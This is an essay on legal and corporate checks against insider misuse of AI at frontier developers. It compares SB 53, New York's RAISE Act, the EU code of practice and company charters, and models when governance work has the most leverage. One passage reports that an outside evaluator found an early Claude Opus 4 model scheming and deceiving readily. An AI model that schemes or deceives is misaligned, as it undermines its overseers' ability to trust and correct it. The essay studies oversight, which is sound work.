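The framework must also cover catastrophic risk from models the company uses internally, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Developers send summaries of their assessments of this risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the summaries are confidential, and lawmakers dropped an earlier requirement to publish the assessments.

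SB 53 forbids retaliation against "covered employees" who report substantial dangers to public safety, or breaches of the act, to managers, the state attorney general or federal authorities. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* describes these employees as those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing critical safety incidents. Lawmakers removed protection for contractors before the bill passed. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and share its reports every quarter with their officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses.

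They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, a trivial sum for a company of OpenAI's size. Bad publicity and scrutiny from the attorney general are probably stronger deterrents.

A law that penalizes companies for breaking their own commitments also gives them a reason to commit to less. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and the EU's code. SB 53's penalties apply to this document, which Not For Private Gain found weaker than OpenAI's voluntary Preparedness Framework. The Preparedness Framework calls for a halt to development when a model reaches certain critical capabilities, and the new framework contains no such commitment. The new framework also applies largely to models that OpenAI releases, while the older one covers internal use as well.

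New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it, and signed the final version on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) finds that it closely tracks SB 53 in many respects. Both laws require large developers to publish and follow a framework. The main difference is that the RAISE Act creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can make rules, so New York could tighten some requirements without passing another law. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026) lists protection for employees who report safety concerns, though it is unclear how much this adds to New York's general whistleblower law, which already covers reports of substantial dangers to the public.

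The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter, which covers the most capable models, agree to assign responsibility for severe risks at every level, including oversight by the board, and to give those responsible enough resources. They also agree to assess risks throughout a model's life and secure it against theft, including by insiders. They must promote a healthy "risk culture", and the code's examples include not retaliating against people who report risks to the authorities.

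OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. Meta still has to comply with the AI Act, and the European Commission has been able to fine developers of these models since August 2026. But the Act mainly concerns models that companies place on the EU market, so it offers little protection against a model that a chief executive keeps for himself.

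On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*. The order cannot repeal a state law, though Congress could override one or a court could strike it down. Hochul still signed the final RAISE Act three months later.

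### Laws and charters compared

| Check | In force in December 2026 | Who can repeal it | Companies it reaches | Misuse by leaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Yes | California's lawmakers; Congress could override it | Main duties apply above $500 million in revenue | Only where it risks a catastrophe |
| RAISE Act | No, from 1 January 2027 | New York's lawmakers; Congress could override it | Main duties apply above $500 million in revenue | Much the same as SB 53 |
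| EU code | Yes, for signatories | A signatory can leave, but the AI Act still applies | Those that sign | Partly, through security against insiders |
| Certificate of incorporation | Yes, once filed | The board and shareholders, and any class with a veto | One company | Whatever its terms cover, but few mention it |

Whether a company can repeal a check on its own matters most at founder-controlled companies. Musk could drop xAI's public benefit status without anyone else's consent, but he cannot exempt xAI from SB 53. Controllers can still lobby for weaker laws, as Delaware's SB 21 shows, and developers could seek further changes to SB 53, but they would have to do so in public and persuade people who do not work for them.

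A state law covers companies whose founders would never have accepted a similar charter term. But under SB 53, a laboratory with little revenue, such as Safe Superintelligence, could train a powerful model and owe only the lighter duties. The law also applies only to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. As training becomes more efficient, a dangerous model could fall below that threshold, just as the imaginary company's $100 million limit stopped covering its best models.

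**Misuse by leaders.** SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage (Emerging Technology Observatory, *California SB 53*, 2025). A chief executive who used a private model to read a regulator's email would cause far less harm than that. Even a very destructive cyberattack might not count if the executive directed it closely, because the law's cyberattack category covers attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

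Hacking is already a crime, but prosecutors need evidence, and the people most likely to have it are the four engineers who help him. They probably aren't covered employees, since their work doesn't involve safety incidents. California's general whistleblower law would protect them if they reported a suspected crime to the authorities. Neither law clearly protects someone who takes a concern to an outside evaluator such as METR, the kind of contact at issue in Tomek Korbak's dismissal from OpenAI.

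A charter can be much more specific than state law. It could define misuse by officers and give a trust its own copy of the access logs, which neither state requires. But the founders would have to agree to these terms while they still needed someone else's consent, whereas lawmakers could impose them on every large developer at any time.

### Staff, evaluators and committees

Staff pressure has changed company policy at least once. In 2018 Google staff revolted over Project Maven, a Pentagon contract that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles promising not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. It removed that promise in February 2025, without needing consent from anyone outside the company. In April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any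 lawful government purpose.

*Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) describes an attempt to prevent that agreement. Alex Turner, a safety researcher, reasoned that Google could manage without a hundred ordinary engineers but might listen to ten who were hard to replace. He and some friends gathered about 250 signatures on a petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. Dean signed a court brief supporting Anthropic, which had refused similar terms, but Turner doubts that he used his leverage to stop Google's own deal. Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal for contract limits and oversight. Hassabis passed it to policy staff, and Google signed the deal before they answered Turner.

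More than 580 employees later signed an open letter against the deal, Nolan reports, and Turner resigned. Dean left in August to start a company, though no public evidence links his departure to the Pentagon. Even if he left in protest, he did so too late to affect the decision. Google also had more to lose by refusing in 2026 than in 2018, because the government had just labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk for refusing.

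Some DeepMind staff in London have since tried to form a union, which would be harder for Google to ignore than a petition. Google declined to recognise it voluntarily and offered talks through ACAS, Britain's conciliation service. If the staff win recognition by law, Google will have to bargain over pay, hours and holidays, but not over military contracts.

Outside evaluators have influenced a model before its release. In 2025 Apollo Research tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and advised against using it, even inside the company, because it schemed and deceived so readily. Anthropic published this advice and released a later version in which it said the problem was largely fixed. But Anthropic had invited the test and could have declined to invite another. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework says only that the company "may solicit and obtain input" from outsiders, so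 OpenAI could stop using outside evaluators without breaking the commitments that California enforces.

Companies can easily abolish voluntary committees. In 2019, Google announced an outside council on AI ethics, with eight members and four meetings planned for the year. It cancelled the council little more than a week later, after an outcry over some of the members (Piper 2019, *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry*). OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. At first, the board that created the committee could have dissolved it just as easily, but the attorneys general's 2025 conditions made that harder.

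## Does founding design decide later leverage?

OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee more than eight years after its founding, yet the committee has more direct power over models than any other part of the structure. That is awkward for the view that people who want to prevent insider misuse should concentrate on the moment when founders set up an AI company. The argument for that view has four premises:

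1. Founders and early investors set a company's control rights at its founding or soon after.
2. Those rights persist.
3. Control rights determine who can check insiders.
4. Later chances to change the rights are rarer, or give reformers less influence.

If all four are true, a given amount of effort does the most good at founding. The cases support each premise only in part.

### The premises against the cases

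| Right | Company founded | Right created | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit control of OpenAI | 2015 | 2015 | None |
| The OpenAI committee's explicit power to halt a release | 2015 | 2025 | 10 years |
| The trust's right to elect Anthropic's directors | 2021 | 2023 | 2 years |
| The 50.1% vote of Anthropic's founders | 2021 | 2026 | 5 years |
| SpaceX's Class B voting rules, as they apply to xAI | 2023 | 2026 | 3 years |

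Only one of these five rights dates from the company's first year, so the first premise is mostly false if "founding" means incorporation. The weaker claim that founding decides whose consent a company will need later is more plausible. OpenAI's founders chose to form a charity, which gave two attorneys general the standing to insist on a stronger committee in 2025, even though the founders had not designed the committee themselves.

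Some governance features last much longer than others, even within one company. OpenAI's 2025 restructuring abolished two of the six main features the company had by 2019 and narrowed two more. xAI's public benefit status lasted fourteen months at most. As in ordinary companies, rights tend to last when someone who wants to keep them can veto a change. Stokel-Walker describes Anthropic's structure as very hard to change because several parties have to agree. But Anthropic amended its certificate in September 2026 and created two new share classes for its listing that autumn. The structure is hard for an outsider to change against the founders' wishes, but much easier to change when the founders and the trust's directors agree.

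The third premise is right about who can dismiss a chief executive, but oversight involves more than dismissal. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal group recommends safeguards, and the chief executive or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release, although the committee can intervene. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen nothing in Anthropic's prospectus that explicitly leaves such decisions to the board. Control rights still affect who fills the supervisory posts. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, according to KSL. The trust chose both, so the founders do not supervise themselves on that committee.

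Whether the fourth premise holds depends on the company's stage. Later openings are common while a start-up must bargain over control at every funding round, and rarer once it can raise money without giving up votes. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before its listing, by Mowshowitz's reading of its registration statement, and new shares cannot dilute the founders' vote. The company will need more money for computing, but its new investors will have little opportunity to demand board seats.

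Some later openings also yield more than others. DeepMind's founders got almost nothing from their last negotiation with Google, whereas the attorneys general won substantial concessions from OpenAI. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law, judges the 2025 settlement stronger than earlier proposals that would have left the nonprofit mainly making grants. An opening can also weaken a check. An academic told Fortune that he would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to modify the settlement if the company's structure made it hard to go public at a reasonable valuation.

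### A simple model of leverage

Leverage here means how much someone can expect to reduce insider misuse by working on a company's structure. It is the product of the chance of influencing the design, the chance that the resulting check survives until someone needs it, and how much the check reduces misuse if it survives.

A founder can write almost any check into a new company's documents, but that check then has to last for many years. A check adopted later, such as during a restructuring, has less time to weaken, but by then more people have interests to protect. The values below are invented.

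| | Chance of influence | Chance of survival | Reduction in misuse | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founding | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.030 |
| One later opening | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.016 |

Work at founding reduces expected misuse by 3%, and work at one later opening reduces it by 1.6%. Work at two later openings therefore roughly matches work at founding, with a reduction of 3.2% if the effects add up, or about 3.1% if succeeding twice is no better than succeeding once.

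The survival figures depend on how long after founding the danger comes. If a check has a 10% chance of disappearing each year, it has an 81% chance of lasting two years and a 31% chance of lasting eleven. The table therefore fits a company whose leaders are first tempted to misuse its AI about eleven years after founding. For a new company that reaches that point in four years, the check's chance of survival is 66%, and the leverage of founding rises to 6.6%.

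Doubling any of the three quantities doubles the leverage, so the formula alone does not make one more important than another. But some are much more uncertain than others. The next table compares founding with a single later opening, changing one value at a time.

| Value changed | Range | Founding's leverage as a multiple of the later opening's |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 1.9 |
| Chance of influencing the founding design | 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.9 to 2.8 |
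| Chance that a founding check survives | 0.1 to 0.6 | 0.6 to 3.8 |
| Chance of influencing the later design | 0.02 to 0.4 | 9.4 down to 0.5 |
| Chance that a later check survives | 0.6 to 0.95 | 2.5 down to 1.6 |
| Reduction in misuse, if equal for both | 0.05 to 0.4 | 1.9 throughout |

The answer depends most on the chance of influencing the later design. Founding is the better time to act unless that chance is above about 19%. The chance varies widely depending on who is trying. An attorney general whose objection could stop OpenAI's restructuring probably had a better than even chance of changing its terms. The Google researchers who petitioned against the Pentagon contract may have had less than a one in fifty chance of influencing the outcome.

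The estimated chance of influencing a company's founding also depends on the person. One half is reasonable for a co-founder or the first large investor, but the chance is zero for people who hear about the company a year later. The argument is therefore much more useful to founders than to regulators, employees or campaigners.

The model also assumes that the company is already known to matter. Most new AI companies will never train a frontier model. If one in twenty does, a campaigner who works on a start-up's founding documents can expect only a twentieth of the 3%, or 0.15%, while work on a later opening at an established developer still gives 1.6%. Working on the founding documents would be the better choice only if the start-up had more than a 53% chance of reaching the frontier. However, it may take far less time. A co-founder can propose a clause in an afternoon, whereas the state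 reviews of OpenAI took more than a year.

The model also understates the importance of founding because early choices can improve someone's position later. Suppose work at founding has a 0.5 chance of giving an outside body a veto, and the veto has a 0.6 chance of lasting until the next restructuring. If it lasts, it raises the chance of adding a good check at that point from 0.1 to 0.4. With the same survival and reduction as before, the veto adds 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.0144, which increases the original 0.03 by almost half. OpenAI's charitable form had this kind of value, which took ten years to appear.

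### Founders who accept limits may need them least

A founder who expects to misuse AI, or dislikes supervision, will refuse a strong trust. The companies with the best founding documents may therefore be the ones whose founders were least dangerous to begin with.

Suppose limits halve the chance of serious misuse, and six of ten founders accept them. Without limits, each of those six has a 2% chance of serious misuse and each of the four who refuse has a 10% chance, so the expected number of cases is 0.52. Limits at the six willing companies prevent 0.06 of a case, about 12% of the total. The same limits at all ten companies would prevent half.

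The usual reply is that limits also bind people who never agreed to them. Founders retire, die or change, and a successor may have spent years trying to get the job. If each of the six willing companies passes to a leader with a 10% chance of misuse, we would expect 1.0 cases of misuse across all ten companies without limits, and the limits would prevent 0.3 of them. This reply is convincing if control passes to someone else before the models become very dangerous, but weak for a company whose founders are likely to be in charge throughout that period, as Anthropic's may be.

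Founders can also accept a limit and then influence who applies it. Anthropic's founders helped select the first trustees, and the trustees now choose their own successors. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that this could help preserve the company's mission or raise questions about the trustees' independence, and he called the choice of five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". A founder could reduce the concern about independence by letting outside bodies appoint trustees, for example a university, a scientific academy and a court naming one each. An honest founder would lose little by this, so investors and staff might take a refusal as a sign that a founder is less honest.

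None of these replies helps with the four founders who refuse. Only law, or pressure from someone whom the founder needs, can reach them.

### What early designers cannot foresee

OpenAI's founders did not anticipate in 2015 that they would need tens of billions of dollars, and DeepMind's founders tied their ethics board to the arrival of AGI, which nobody could date. Most early designers worried about investors rather than a chief executive with an unreleased model. A rule they made hard to change might protect against a lesser danger while making a greater one harder to address.

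In the model, mistakes can make a check reduce misuse by less, or even increase it. Suppose a founding check has a 75% chance of reducing misuse by a fifth and a 25% chance of increasing it by a fifth, perhaps because it gives a permanent veto to a person who later helps the chief executive. The average reduction falls from 0.2 to 0.1, and the leverage of founding falls from 0.03 to 0.015. That is slightly less than the leverage of one later opening, if people have learned enough by then to avoid the mistake.

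Designers can reduce this risk by fixing who may decide and what information they get, while leaving detailed rules open. OpenAI's charitable form was useful in 2025 although nobody had predicted the details of the restructuring. A right to inspect all large computing jobs would stay useful if training methods changed, whereas a $100 million spending threshold might not. But broad powers make the outcome depend more on the people who hold them. An inspector who can examine anything may still choose to look at very little, and a captured trust can do more harm if its powers are broad.

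### Companies that already exist

The leading developers already exist, so advice about founding may come too late for the companies where misuse would do the most harm. New companies can still use it. People who leave the largest laboratories often start their own, as Mira Murati and Ilya Sutskever did, and some of these companies raise billions of dollars within months. Their founders have strong bargaining power when they raise this money and usually know the history of OpenAI's board.

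Spin-offs and joint ventures are easier to overlook. If an established developer moves a dangerous line of research into a separate company, that company gets its own certificate of incorporation, and the parent's trust has no rights under it unless someone writes them in. The best time to demand those rights is before the staff and model weights move, while the parent's directors can still refuse the transfer.

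Government projects could be the most important new foundings. Forethought considers AI-enabled coups especially likely if one project has far more powerful systems than its competitors, and a national project that absorbed several laboratories could have that lead. Its insiders would include a head of state, over whom a company board has no authority. The legislature that funded the project could require an inspector with access to the computing records, and require that the reports go to legislators from more than one party. It would have to do this before officials had spent years working without such oversight.

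Companies can also adopt some checks long after they incorporate. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, said on the Future of Life Institute's podcast that AI systems that put the law above the chief executive's orders should be in place before AI progress becomes very fast. These systems would also report suspicious activity to several powerful people. A company can introduce them with any new generation of models, without a shareholder vote. There may be little time to do so, since Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's registration statement to mean that the company's core business plan is to make AI that improves AI.

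### A listing as a second founding

A company's listing is something like a second founding, because the share classes it adopts then may last for decades. Anthropic's registration statement ties both the founders' controlling share and the employees' voting class to the completion of the offering.

However, a listing leaves less room to redesign a company's governance than its founding does, because the people negotiating already hold rights and bargain to keep them. Many of them will also become much richer if the offering succeeds, so they have a reason to avoid anything that might delay it. Public investors take no part in the negotiation. They can decline to buy, but they bought SpaceX's shares despite some of the weakest shareholder rights of any large American company. A listing therefore gives founders a better chance to reshape governance than it gives anyone who wants to restrain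 them, unless somebody else has a veto.

At OpenAI, the Foundation has one, and California's attorney general must get notice before the Foundation agrees to weaken its special shares. If that notice gives the attorney general a 0.6 chance of adding a useful check, the leverage is 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.096, three times the invented value for founding. The attorney general could ask for the committee's right of approval to be written into the certificate, which would protect it better than the current private contract does.

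### Designs that leave room for change

Designers face a conflict between making a check last and letting later people correct it. Four devices deal with this in different ways.

| Device | What it does | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause | Ends a power unless others renew it | Founders' extra votes | May take effect after the danger has come |
| Scheduled review | Forces a decision at set intervals | Thresholds that go out of date | The controller may ignore it, or use it to remove checks |
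| Asymmetric amendment rule | Makes checks easier to add than to remove | Rights to records and inspection | Bad checks accumulate |
| Reserve power | Lies unused until a stated event | Dangers that founders accept as possible but remote | People may dispute whether the event has happened |

Under a **sunset clause**, a power expires unless its holder gathers enough votes to keep it, so reformers no longer need the votes to take it away. This suits a founder's extra votes but would be dangerous for an inspection right, because a chief executive could get rid of the right by waiting. Anthropic applies this distinction to some extent. By Lichtenberg's account, the founders' share can expire and the trust's cannot, although the founders control most of the timing.

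Scheduled reviews deliberately create chances to change the rules later. A certificate could require an independent committee to examine the company's safety thresholds every two years and publish its advice, and require the board to vote on each recommendation. That would have helped with the outdated spending limit in the training-run example. But each review is also a chance to attack existing checks. If each review has a 10% chance of removing a check that would otherwise have been safe, the check has a 59% chance of surviving five reviews. Reviewers should therefore be allowed to propose changes to the thresholds, but not the removal of the inspector.

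At a founder-controlled company, a review also needs a default that takes effect if the founder ignores the review. For example, the founder's veto over a lower threshold might lapse unless he gives public reasons within 60 days.

An **asymmetric amendment rule** could let a majority of directors give overseers new information rights, but require the overseers' consent to withdraw them. Its drafters would have to define "check" carefully, because otherwise a founder could call his own veto a check on the trust and make that permanent too. It would be safer to limit the rule to a short list of powers, such as access to records, inspection of hardware and a short pause in a model's use, and to give them only to people whom management does not appoint. The overseers should also be able to approve the removal of a rule that has turned out badly, so that only rules they want to keep are hard to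 remove.

Reserve powers are easier for founders to accept, because founders give up nothing at first. Anthropic's filing contains several contingent rules, mainly about succession, and KSL quotes their aim, to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". A reserve power against insider misuse might give the trust full access to records whenever fewer than twenty people can use the company's strongest model.

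The event should be something outsiders can observe without management's help, unlike the arrival of AGI in DeepMind's agreement. A rule about access to a secret model would need hardware records that management cannot alter. Overseers also lose the skill to use a power they never exercise, so they should test it occasionally, perhaps by tracing one ordinary model from training to use.

Delaware law makes some checks easier to add than to remove. Section 122(18) lets a board grant consent rights to shareholders by contract. Founders have the most obvious use for these rights, but Anthropic's trust is a shareholder too. The board could probably agree to require the trustees' consent before anyone uses an unreleased model without standard logging, provided that the agreement does not contradict the certificate of incorporation. The trustees might promise confidentiality in return. If the other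 three directors opposed the contract, all four of the trust's directors would have to support it.
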